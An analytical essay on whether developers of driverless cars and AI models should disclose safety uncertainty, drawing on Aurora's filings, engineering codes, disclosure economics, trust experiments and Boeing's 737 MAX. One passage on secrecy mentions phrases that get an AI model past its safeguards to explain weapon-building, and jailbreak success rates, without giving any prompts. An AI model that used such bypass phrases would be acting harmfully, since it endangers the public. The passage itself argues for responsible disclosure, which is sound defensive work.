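### Moral hazard

*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, by NASA safety engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner, describes how autonomous systems can encourage people to take undue risks. For example, an owner may introduce a system without accepting full responsibility for its failures, so somebody else bears the losses.

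A rough calculation shows how this can distort a decision about release. Widen put the official American value of a human life at about $11 million, and said that some states required as little as $1 million of insurance. Suppose a company would earn $30 million by releasing its car six months early, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that the car has a fault that will kill 20 people before anyone fixes it. The expected harm is 0.2 × 20 × $11 million, or $44 million, which exceeds the gain. But if the company expects to pay only $1 million per death, its own expected cost is $4 million, and it expects to come out $26 million ahead by releasing early. A court can award more than the minimum insurance covers, but a start-up with no other money can't pay the difference.

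Developers can face strong financial pressure to release a product. Koopman points out that venture capital often commits a company to producing something within about five years, which has proved far too short for driverless vehicles. Founders who plan to sell the company may also leave safety to the next owner. He doesn't assume that anybody is dishonest. Many engineers sincerely believe that they are making the world safer, and some founders sincerely believe that a system is safe once they have removed the bugs. But when a company gains from releasing a product and also judges whether it is ready, somebody without that interest needs to check its judgement. An outsider can't do this without knowing what the company is unsure about.

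Liability is another remedy. Widen wanted companies to be strictly liable for crashes and to carry $10 million or $15 million of insurance. In the example above, a company that had to pay the full $11 million per death would make the right choice out of self-interest. That would considerably weaken this argument for disclosure. But payment would not help the people who died, and the company might still be too optimistic about the 1 in 5 chance.

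In the other kind of moral hazard that Morris and colleagues describe, people near the machine come to trust it and take more risks themselves. A pedestrian who has seen a hundred robotaxis stop may step out in front of the next one without looking. Bystanders therefore have their own reason to know the limits of a car's abilities.

### Aurora's standard for deployment

Aurora's stock market listing involved most of these problems. In July 2021 the company agreed to merge with Reinvent Technology Partners Y, a listed shell company set up to buy a private one. The deal valued Aurora at $11 billion, although it had not yet begun commercial operations. Reinvent Technology Partners Y (2021) filed a registration statement, called a Form S-4, to inform the shareholders who had to vote on the merger, and this is the filing Widen criticised. The shareholders could also take their money back, and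 they withdrew about $0.8 billion, for whatever reasons.

Two days after the merger closed, the combined company filed Aurora Innovation's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021). Its list of technical challenges includes making a system that is "sufficiently safe", as determined by Aurora, regulators, partners, customers and the general public. The phrase doesn't specify whose judgment would prevail if they disagreed, or which of Widen's two deployment standards Aurora would follow.

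The same Aurora filing mentions an expectation of "better-than-a-human driving performance" among the challenges facing the industry. Aurora could point to this, but it is not a promise about what the company would achieve before removing the driver. A company could share that expectation and still plan to meet it several years after deployment.

Widen also found a mistake in the S-4's reasoning, which he read as inferring that crashes would fall because computers don't make human errors. Suppose people have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 94 of which would not have happened without human error. A computer that avoids all 94 but causes *m* crashes of its own will have 6 + *m*, so it is safer only if *m* is less than 94. Nobody can work out *m* from the number of human errors. In the roundtable, Koopman and colleagues gave examples of errors a person would be unlikely to make, such as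 mistaking bare legs or brown trousers for tree trunks. Widen thought driverless vehicle companies had no reasonable basis for estimating how often such errors would happen.

The number 94 comes from a statistic the industry often used. Widen objected that it covered crashes a person might have helped avoid, which are different from crashes people caused. Better evidence about human errors would not solve the problem either. Aurora later simulated its software in place of the drivers who had started real fatal crashes on a Texas highway, but like Waymo's simulations of human crashes, this could not reveal new kinds of error.

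Meanwhile, Aurora planned public awareness and education campaigns, although the benefits they described were still only hoped for. It also warned investors that it could not commercialise its technology as intended without sufficient trust. Widen thought the industry was in an awkward position because it needed people to believe the vehicles were safe before it could deploy them, but could not yet demonstrate that they were.

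Widen was also unimpressed by the S-4's statement of values. In it, Aurora promised to "operate with integrity" and to be reasonable, but described good judgement as having the best interests of the company and its partners in mind, which leaves out pedestrians. Aurora had lost $214.5 million in 2020 and another $188.6 million in the first three months of 2021, so Widen wanted procedures to protect its safety decisions from financial pressure.

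Widen mainly wanted companies to disclose which standard they would use for deployment. Investors need to know because a company that plans to release vehicles more dangerous than human drivers should expect more deaths, more lawsuits and perhaps an order to stop. Members of the public need to know because some of them would be among those killed. A company can disclose its standard without knowing how safe its vehicles are, because it chooses the standard itself. Aurora might have replied that it was years from deployment and had not yet chosen, but that answer would also have been useful to an investor.

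Aurora did become more open. In August 2021, before the merger closed, it published a framework for its safety case (Aurora, 2021). According to Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021), the company argued that sharing its safety claims, with detailed evidence for each, was the best way to determine when the technology was safe. Aurora (2022) promised not to launch driverless trucks until their safety case was complete. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* reports that the company has since completed safety cases for several releases, each showing that the trucks were "acceptably safe" without a human behind the wheel.

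A completed safety case is much better than a vague phrase because the company has to set out an argument that others can criticise. But readers cannot tell from the words "acceptably safe" alone whether a truck is safer than a human driver, or how sure Aurora is. Other people's doubts can still matter after the company has settled its own. OECD's *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes how Aurora began putting a human observer in the front seat on some trips after its manufacturing partner raised concerns about prototype parts. The partner knew enough to be worried and was in a position to do something about it.

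### Engineers' own codes

Engineers and programmers have professional duties whatever their employers decide. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. That rule applies to dangers the engineer has already recognised. Engineers must also include "all relevant and pertinent information" in professional reports and avoid "omitting a material fact", so a report would have to disclose that an estimate was based on too few miles. However, an engineer who isn't asked for a report could comply with this reporting rule by staying silent.

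Members of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, promise "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The word "might" means the promise covers possible dangers as well as certain ones, although a member still has to identify some factor to disclose. Members also promise to be "honest and realistic" when they make claims based on the available data.

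Of the three codes, the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) goes furthest because it clearly covers uncertainty, while the other two cover it mainly through their rules on honest reporting. The ACM's code calls for disclosure of "all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" to the appropriate parties. It also requires thorough evaluation of risks, with extraordinary care for machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess them frequently as people use it, "or it should not be deployed".

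All three codes bind individuals, but companies usually decide what to release and announce. The NSPE also forbids engineers from revealing a client's information without permission unless the law or the code allows it. Widen suspected that whistleblowing by a junior engineer would have limited effect.

### A duty to find out

A duty to disclose only known problems is flawed because a developer that tests less will usually have less to disclose. Suppose one company tests its cars in 50 unusual conditions and finds that they perform badly in three, while another company tests its cars in none. The first company has to report three problems, while the second can truthfully say it knows of none.

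Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the law rewarded chemical companies for this kind of ignorance. People who sued a manufacturer had to prove that its product had made them ill, which they could rarely do if nobody had studied the product. Research cost the manufacturer money and might give its victims the evidence they needed. Ignorance protected manufacturers most when the harm was a disease like cancer, which appears years later and has many possible causes.

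Wagner proposed requiring manufacturers to do a minimum of safety testing. If a company had not done this testing, and its product could plausibly have caused someone's illness, the company would have to prove that the product did not cause it. Skipping the tests would then leave the company without the evidence it needed to defend itself.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, went further in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). She proposed that victims should no longer have to prove that a substance could cause their kind of illness. Companies would instead be liable for negligently failing to develop and share the information people needed to assess the risk. Berger thought a company wronged people by exposing them to a possible danger without giving them the chance to decide about it for themselves.

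Berger and Aaron Twerski later applied this idea to medicines. Doctors had prescribed the drug Parlodel, which was suspected of causing strokes, to stop new mothers producing milk. Few women needed the drug, so many would presumably have refused it if they had known of the suspicion. Berger and Twerski argued that a woman who had a stroke should be able to claim compensation for losing an informed choice, even if scientists could not establish that Parlodel caused it. Their proposal comes very close to a duty to disclose uncertainty itself.

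The drawback is that companies could pay for harm they did not cause. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 while facing lawsuits over birth defects, and pregnant women lost a useful medicine even though the research did not show that it caused the defects. Wagner's proposal carries less of this risk because a company can clear itself by showing that its product is harmless.

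Wagner's argument also applies less strongly to driverless cars than to chemicals. When a car hits somebody, it is usually clear which car was involved, so the developer can't hide the harm by failing to study it. Ignorance may still help the developer deny that it knew of the fault. The argument is stronger for AI models, since it can be very hard to establish that a model's advice contributed to somebody's illness or suicide.

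No developer can investigate everything. A sensible way to decide which tests to run would be to compare each test's cost with the harm it might prevent. Suppose a $200,000 test has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill two people. If each life is valued at $11 million, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 2 × $11 million, or $220,000, so the developer should run the test. Often the cheapest investigation is to read what other people have already found, such as the federal committee's warning that preceded San Francisco's power cut.

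### Doesn't everyone know that new technology is risky?

The public's expectation that new technology will have faults doesn't excuse a developer from disclosing specific uncertainties. Patients know that surgery is risky, but Canterbury's surgeon still had to tell him about the risk of paralysis. Likewise, a cyclist may know that the safety of driverless cars is uncertain without knowing whether the ones on her street have ever been tested in heavy rain. A company is also inconsistent if it relies on the public's caution while paying for a campaign to reduce it.

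Another reply is that sellers have no general duty to volunteer what they know. Cicero discussed a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine, knowing that more ships are on the way and that the price will collapse if he tells the buyers. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon thought the merchant could keep quiet as long as he didn't lie, while his pupil Antipater thought the merchant had to tell them. Cicero agreed with Antipater, but market practice has mostly been closer to Diogenes's view.

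Even if Diogenes was right about grain, his view is hard to apply to dangerous machines. A developer creates the danger it keeps quiet about, whereas the merchant did not cause the famine. The developer's silence can also get people killed, while the merchant's costs his customers money. The usual reason for letting sellers keep secrets is that buyers can ask questions, bargain or go elsewhere, but a pedestrian can't do any of these. Diogenes's view does justify keeping a good deal of ordinary business information private, such as a company's costs or the date of its next model.

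### Which doubts matter enough to disclose?

The hardest objection to answer is that engineers could fill thousands of pages with things they aren't sure of, and nobody would read them. The court in Canterbury v. Spence faced the same problem with surgical risks and required doctors to disclose only the material ones. Securities law has a similar test for what matters to investors.

One could say that a doubt about safety is material if learning about it would give a reasonable person good reason to act differently. That person might be exposed to the system, or might make decisions for people who are. The doubt can be material even if nobody can resolve it yet. For example, the fire service can plan for stalled robotaxis without knowing whether a power cut will stall them.

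| Doubt | Material? |
|---|---|
| Whether the cars can drive in snow, when they operate only in Phoenix | No, because Phoenix hardly ever has snow |
| Whether the same cars can drive in snow, when they operate in Denver | Yes, because passengers can stay at home and the city can restrict the service |
| Whether the cars cause 80% or 84% fewer injuries than human drivers | No, because almost nobody would behave differently |
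| Whether they are 10% safer than human drivers or 10% more dangerous | Yes, because a regulator might refuse to allow them |
| Whether they can reliably detect road workers at dusk | Yes, even if a fault is unlikely, because a site manager can close a lane |

The last example depends on how bad the result would be as well as how likely it is. A 2% chance that a car can't detect road workers deserves a warning, but the same chance that its air conditioning will fail does not.

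Developers would still have to apply this test themselves, and they have an interest in finding their doubts immaterial. It would help if they had to ask what the person at risk would want to know, instead of what they think that person should worry about. They could also treat any serious disagreement among their engineers as material unless they can explain why it isn't.

Small doubts can also add up. If a car has 50 untested conditions, each with an independent 1% chance of hiding a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The risk from each condition may be too small to warrant its own warning, but most people would want to know about the combined risk, and a developer could tell them in one sentence.

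## Could mandatory disclosure do more harm than good?

Even if developers ought to share their doubts, forcing them to may be unwise. Some economists have argued that companies would disclose the important facts without a law. Others think a law could leave everyone knowing less, because companies that must publish bad results have less reason to look for them. Many people worry that frank talk about risk frightens the public away from technology that would have protected them.

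### Would companies disclose without a law?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that even sellers who care only about profit will reveal how good their products are. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose three companies sell automated cars. A buyer who knew how safe each car was would pay $30,000 for the safest, $20,000 for the next safest and $10,000 for the most dangerous. Buyers know that all three kinds exist but can't tell which company makes which. If a company doesn't disclose how safe its car is, buyers offer it the average value of the cars they haven't yet identified.

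| Companies that have disclosed | Offer to each silent company |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| The safest | $15,000 |
| The safest and the middling one | $10,000 |

The company with the safest car loses $10,000 a sale while all three companies stay silent, so it publishes its test results. Buyers then offer only $15,000 for each of the other two cars, which is less than the second-safest car is worth, so its maker publishes too. Buyers then know that the remaining company makes the most dangerous car.

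Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that this works even with a single seller. In his example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. If the seller says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a company would gain nothing by calling its cars "sufficiently safe", because buyers would assume the lowest level of safety the phrase could honestly describe. The law would then only need to forbid lying.

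The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman assumed that sellers can't lie, that anyone can check their claims for free after the sale, and that buyers know the seller knows the truth. He contrasted the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's claim to have driven two million test miles in heavy rain is like the diamond's weight, but its claim to have no other serious doubts is closer to the doctor's and harder to check.

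Driverless car companies have not behaved as the argument predicts. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash record, which should have pushed its competitors to do the same or lose customers. Those competitors still publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### When silence could mean ignorance

Unravelling stops early if some sellers don't know how good their products are. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts from shareholders partly because a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

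The car example shows how this works. Suppose there are now 600 companies, with equal numbers making each kind of car, and half of them have tested their cars. The 300 that haven't tested have nothing to disclose, and their cars are worth $20,000 on average. Of the 300 that have, 100 discover that they make the most dangerous kind and keep quiet. Buyers can't tell these 100 from the untested 300, so they should offer any silent company $17,500:

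(300 × $20,000 + 100 × $10,000) / 400 = $17,500

Companies with middling cars still do better by disclosing. But a company that knows its car is worth only $10,000 can sell it for $17,500 by saying nothing. Companies that never tested lose $2,500 a car, because buyers suspect them of hiding something and they can't prove otherwise.

Buyers offer a silent company less when they expect companies to have tested. If nine in ten companies had tested, the offer would fall to $12,500. With a new technology, though, buyers have good reason to believe that a silent developer doesn't know how safe its system is, so unravelling is weakest when safety is most uncertain.

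People may also be too trusting when a seller keeps quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from one to five and chose whether to show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Senders could keep quiet but couldn't lie, and guessers knew that the sender had seen the number, so they couldn't mistake silence for ignorance.

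If everyone had reasoned like Grossman's buyers, senders would have revealed every number above one, and guessers would have taken silence to mean a one. A guesser who ignored the sender's motive would have guessed three, the average of the five numbers. In practice, senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of the hidden ones. Senders predicted accurately, on average, what guessers would do, and how much they hid depended strongly on those predictions.

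Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among players who did not get repeated feedback. People deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi are in a similar position, since they rarely find out afterwards what the company withheld.

Disclosure is also incomplete in real markets. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research and listed eight assumptions behind unravelling, any of which can fail. Restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulators required them to disclose them. Cigarette companies were reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the subject put people off smoking altogether. A robotaxi company might hesitate for the same reason to advertise that its cars hit fewer cyclists than its rivals' cars do.

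Bystanders pose a more basic problem, because unravelling depends on buyers paying more for a safer product. Suppose two cars are equally safe for their passengers, but one is twice as likely to hit a cyclist. If buyers care only about their own safety, they will pay the same for both, so the maker of the more dangerous car loses nothing by not disclosing the risk.

Grossman thought warranties could take the place of disclosure when sellers can't prove their claims. Buyers would assume that a company offering less than a full warranty was hiding poor quality. A developer could similarly promise to pay for all the harm its cars do, including to pedestrians, which would tell people something about its confidence. But Grossman assumed that sellers know how likely their product is to fail, and a developer that has no idea of its crash rate doesn't know how much it is promising to pay. A start-up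 that would go bankrupt after two deaths also risks little by making the promise, because it couldn't pay for any further harm.

### Would companies stop testing?

A disclosure law could also give companies less to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), by A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard, presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, a company starts out not knowing how much harm its product does. It can pay for a test to find out, whose cost varies between companies. Buyers suffer the harm, and in the basic version the company isn't liable for it. The government can find out whether a company has tested but doesn't know what the test would cost.

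One of their examples shows how a disclosure law can backfire. Scaled up to 1,000 potential buyers, it has 900 who value the product at $5 and 100 who value it at $7. There is a one in four chance that the product does $4 of harm to each user; otherwise it does $6. Production costs nothing, but testing costs $200 for half the companies and $1,000 for the rest.

Suppose companies must publish their test results. If a company doesn't test, buyers expect $5.50 of harm, so only the keenest 100 will buy, at $1.50 each, and the company earns $150. If it tests and finds the lower harm, all 1,000 will pay $1, and it earns $1,000. If it finds the higher harm, only the keenest 100 will pay $1, and it earns $100. On average it earns $325 by testing, which is $175 more than without a test. The cheapest test costs $200, so no company tests.

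If companies may keep bad results to themselves, a company that publishes nothing earns about $129, whether or not it has tested. Testing gives a company a one in four chance of earning $1,000 instead, which raises its expected earnings by about $218, so companies whose test costs $200 will run it. The benefit to society, after subtracting harm and the cost of testing, averages $163 per product, compared with $150 when companies must publish.

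The gain comes entirely from companies that discover their product is less harmful than people feared and disclose this, which allows 900 more people to buy it. Companies that discover their product is more harmful than people feared say nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell give another example in which a duty to disclose works better. The only difference is that the lower harm has an 80% chance. Testing is now worth $220 even to a company that must publish its results, so the same companies test under either rule. The benefit to society is $790 per product with mandatory disclosure and $700 without it. Under voluntary disclosure, companies with bad results keep quiet, and 900 people buy a product that is worth $5 to them but does them $6 of harm.

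Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better. In their first example, voluntary disclosure helps only if the cheaper test costs between $175 and about $218. If it cost $150, companies would test under both rules, and if it cost $250, they would test under neither.

The effect of mandatory disclosure can depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product, so a company that took enough care has the same reasons to hide bad results as it would without liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then don't need to know about the risk, because they will receive full compensation and the price will already reflect the expected cost of harm. In the basic model, mandatory disclosure therefore makes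 no difference under strict liability.

A strictly liable company gains by telling buyers bad news about its product's safety if buyers can protect themselves, for example by driving slowly in snow, and if careless buyers lose their right to compensation. This holds only if companies compensate victims in full, which they can't do for a death or when they are bankrupt.

The model also leaves out two things that matter a great deal for risky systems. First, it assumes a company can't use what it learns to make its product safer. Real developers test largely to fix the faults they find, so they have a strong reason to test even if they must publish the results. Fixing faults before release also leaves them with less bad news to report. Second, the model counts harm only to buyers. If a product endangers bystanders too, companies that hide bad results do more damage than the examples suggest.

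Companies could still respond to a disclosure law in ways that are hard to detect. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can discover what a company knows by demanding documents and making people testify under oath. But safety doubts often begin as an engineer's hunch. If managers expect to have to publish every written concern, they may discourage engineers from recording their doubts, which would make the company's own decisions worse.

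### Would a duty to test solve the problem?

One remedy is to make companies investigate as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that companies should have to disclose everything they find if regulators can perfectly control how much companies test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

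In their first example, the effect of mandatory disclosure depends largely on which companies have to test. Suppose a regulator knows which ones have the $200 test and requires only those to run it and publish the result. Society gains the same $163 per product as under voluntary disclosure, and no company can hide a bad result. If the regulator instead requires every company to test, those whose test costs $1,000 will give up their product, because it would earn less than that on average. The benefit falls to about $88 per product, which is worse than having no tests at all.

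A subsidy would avoid that mistake. If the government paid $50 towards each test, the cheaper test would cost companies $150, less than the $175 it is worth to them. They would choose to test even though they had to publish the results, and the regulator wouldn't need to know anyone's costs.

Losing an untested product isn't always bad. In the example, buyers would only have broken even, because the price equals the benefit they expect, so the company bears the loss. If the product might also kill pedestrians, a regulator could reasonably decide that a company unable to afford the test shouldn't sell it.

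No list of required tests can include hazards that nobody has imagined. A regulator could not have asked about yellow raincoats before Koopman's team discovered the problem. Developers therefore need some reason to look for hazards on their own. A rule could give them one by requiring them to disclose which important conditions they haven't tested, so that buyers and regulators can hold those gaps against them.

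Companies can also game whatever they have to report. Dranove and Jin describe evidence that public report cards encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, who would have made their results look worse. A robotaxi company that had to publish one injury rate might similarly keep its cars on easy streets. This is a much better reason to require figures that account for driving conditions than to let companies publish nothing.

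### Does candour frighten people away?

Another objection is that people who hear about uncertainty might stop using the technology or stop trusting whoever told them. Researchers studying COVID-19 vaccines found that use and trust can move in opposite directions, though critics of openness often treat them as the same thing.

Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and three colleagues ran experiments on how health authorities should talk about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The paper's title states the main result, "Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust". Vague reassurance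 did not increase acceptance either, and it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

The critics are right that bad news can put people off. But the people who were put off trusted the health authorities more, which matters if those authorities later need the public to believe them about something else.

Disclosing uncertainty about a number seems to do little damage to trust if the speaker states the uncertainty precisely. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also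 saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The researchers measured differences between the groups in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between people.

| | Loss of trust with a range | Loss of trust with a verbal warning |
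|---|---|---|
| In the number | 0.17 (could be chance) | 0.75 |
| In the writers of the report | None detected | 0.28 |

By the usual conventions, 0.75 is a fairly large effect and 0.28 is a small one. People who saw the range realised the number was uncertain but trusted it about as much as people who saw no range. In a second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, the verbal warning again reduced trust in the number but did not clearly reduce trust in its source. People's existing opinions on a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

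*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that broadly supports these findings. Its 10,519 participants saw statistics about COVID-19, with or without a range. Seeing a range may have slightly reduced their trust in the number, but it had no effect on their trust in the source.

Older results are more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research by Johnson and Slovic on government estimates of environmental health risks. In one study, about a third of people thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis of several studies found that 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Openness about uncertainty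 therefore seems to gain more people's confidence than it loses.

Disclosing uncertainty can also help with people who are already suspicious. In April 2021, researchers compared a persuasive vaccine message, adapted from the website of Britain's National Health Service, with messages that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. The study involved 2,928 British adults, according to the Communication Initiative, a public communication network. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers overall found the balanced messages no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and that people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

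*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt they had not received key information, including about uncertainties and harms. People are not always good at explaining their own opinions, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that reassurance can also do harm.

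This is only indirect evidence about developers. People may give a company that profits from its product less credit for honesty than they give a health authority. The unemployment range also extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and no lives depended on it. A developer might have to admit that its car could be from 40% safer to 30% more dangerous than a human driver, and people may well find that alarming.

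Readers may also fail to notice how large the disclosed uncertainty is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. A developer of self-driving cars could publish a very wide range and keep most readers' trust because they didn't understand it. The developer would do better to add that the range includes the possibility that its cars kill more people than human drivers do.

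### May a developer keep quiet because people would act?

A safety warning can lead to injuries or deaths if it scares people into choosing something more dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi service with Waymo's record publishes an alarming notice about conditions it hasn't tested, and its passengers make a million miles of trips in ordinary cars instead. Based on Waymo's own figures, the notice would lead to about three more injury crashes. The result could be worse if some of those passengers drive after drinking. This harm is a reason for the company to say nothing, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

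A developer can argue that disclosure would frighten people away from a safer option only if it has good evidence that its system is safer than the alternative. If it doesn't know whether its car is safer than a human driver, it also doesn't know whether the people frightened away are making a mistake, so this excuse for hiding safety uncertainty gets weaker as the uncertainty becomes more serious.

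A developer with good safety evidence can usually publish it alongside its doubts. Passengers who learn that a robotaxi service has never operated in a flood, but injures far fewer people than human drivers do, can take the bus during a flood and use robotaxis the rest of the year. Some people will still overreact, but hiding a doubt also takes the choice away from everyone who would have reacted sensibly.

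Doctors have also argued that disclosure can do more harm than good. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, the court accepted that a doctor could withhold a risk if hearing about it would make the patient too ill or distressed to decide rationally, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thought necessary. People who call for openness about vaccines have similar reasons. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* points out that some of them see it simply as an ethical imperative, and that some countries require informed consent to vaccination.

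The case for silence is even weaker when the people who would act on a disclosure are regulators or city councillors, whose job is to decide whether a danger is acceptable. A company that withholds a doubt because the council might restrict its cars is making that decision for the council, despite having a financial interest in the outcome.

Keeping quiet for a short time is easier to defend. A company that sees a strange result on Monday may need until Wednesday to find out whether the cause is a fault or a mistake in its data, and a false alarm would help nobody. But if the suspected fault could kill someone, the company should be willing to stop the cars while it checks.

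### Trade secrets

A disclosure law could force companies to reveal legitimate trade secrets to their competitors. Someone who has spent years designing a sensor shouldn't have to publish the design merely because the sensor is part of a dangerous machine.

Companies can call almost anything a business secret. Dye treats information as proprietary if disclosing it could change a company's future earnings. That definition is useful for studying what managers reveal, but it would make nearly every serious safety doubt proprietary, since customers might leave if they heard about it. A company that loses money because people found out its product might kill them has no reasonable complaint, unlike one that loses money because a rival copied its invention.

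Disclosing most safety doubts would reveal little about how a system works. A company can say that its cars sometimes brake late for cyclists at dusk, or how many miles they have driven in snow, without explaining how their cameras work or publishing its software.

Disclosing some doubts does help competitors. If a company spends $5 million discovering that its cars misread temporary road signs, its rivals can check for the same problem almost for free. That is good for road users, but it gives every company a reason to leave the research to others, much like the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model. If all the companies must share their findings, each at least gets something back. For example, if five companies each find a different fault, each gives away one discovery and receives four.

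Outsiders also can't tell from what a company reveals whether it has a good reason to keep the rest secret. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose selectively. A company might publish 20 pages of safety data and withhold one more that contains either a valuable design or an embarrassing test result. Someone who can read the missing page has to check, which could be a regulator or an independent engineer who has promised to keep the design secret but is free to publish a conclusion about its safety.

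### Information that helps attackers

A more serious reason for secrecy is that some information would help people cause harm on purpose. Suppose a developer discovers that a particular sticker makes its cars drive through stop signs, or that a certain phrase makes an AI model explain how to build a weapon. If the developer publishes either, somebody will probably use it.

A developer can still disclose that outside testers got past its AI model's safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts, while withholding the prompts they used. People deciding whether to rely on the model need to know how often the safeguards fail, and publishing that rate gives little help to an attacker, who mainly needs the wording of a prompt that works.

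Disclosing uncertainty is occasionally dangerous. A developer that publicly admits it has never checked whether its model will help with a specific kind of attack tells criminals what to try next. In such cases, the developer should give the details to people who can run the check or prepare a defence, and describe the gap to everyone else in more general terms.

This kind of secrecy should also end once the danger has passed. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the maker has time to repair it but can't ignore it forever. A developer could follow a similar rule for flaws in its own system. If it can't repair a flaw, it may have to keep the details secret for as long as people use the system. In that case, an outside body should decide whether the system should stay in use.

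These reasons don't justify withholding information from everyone. A developer may need to keep trade secrets from competitors and security flaws from attackers, but it can still disclose both to an inspector who is bound to secrecy. If no inspector has the power to act, the developer can give the details to independent experts and let them publish their judgement. It can also tell the public that it has withheld something, who has examined it and when they will examine it again.

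## What happened when organisations withheld or announced their doubts?

People who argue about disclosure often predict how others would react, for example that customers would panic or regulators would ban a useful product. Investigators and researchers have documented a few cases closely enough to check such predictions. Boeing, the drug company Merck and the robotaxi company Cruise each withheld or played down safety information that people could have used. In April 2021, by contrast, American health officials announced that six cases of a rare illness had made them unsure about a COVID-19 vaccine.

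### Boeing's 737 MAX

When Boeing put larger engines on its 737 airliner, the aircraft became less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly force the nose down even if it was not too high. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

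The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents. No rule required it to tell airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

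Boeing's engineers also settled some of their doubts too quickly. In June 2016 one asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. Another asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot might try to counter MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before their aircraft crashed.

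Those pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing badly wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. An internal email from 2013 records a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid extra training and closer FAA scrutiny.

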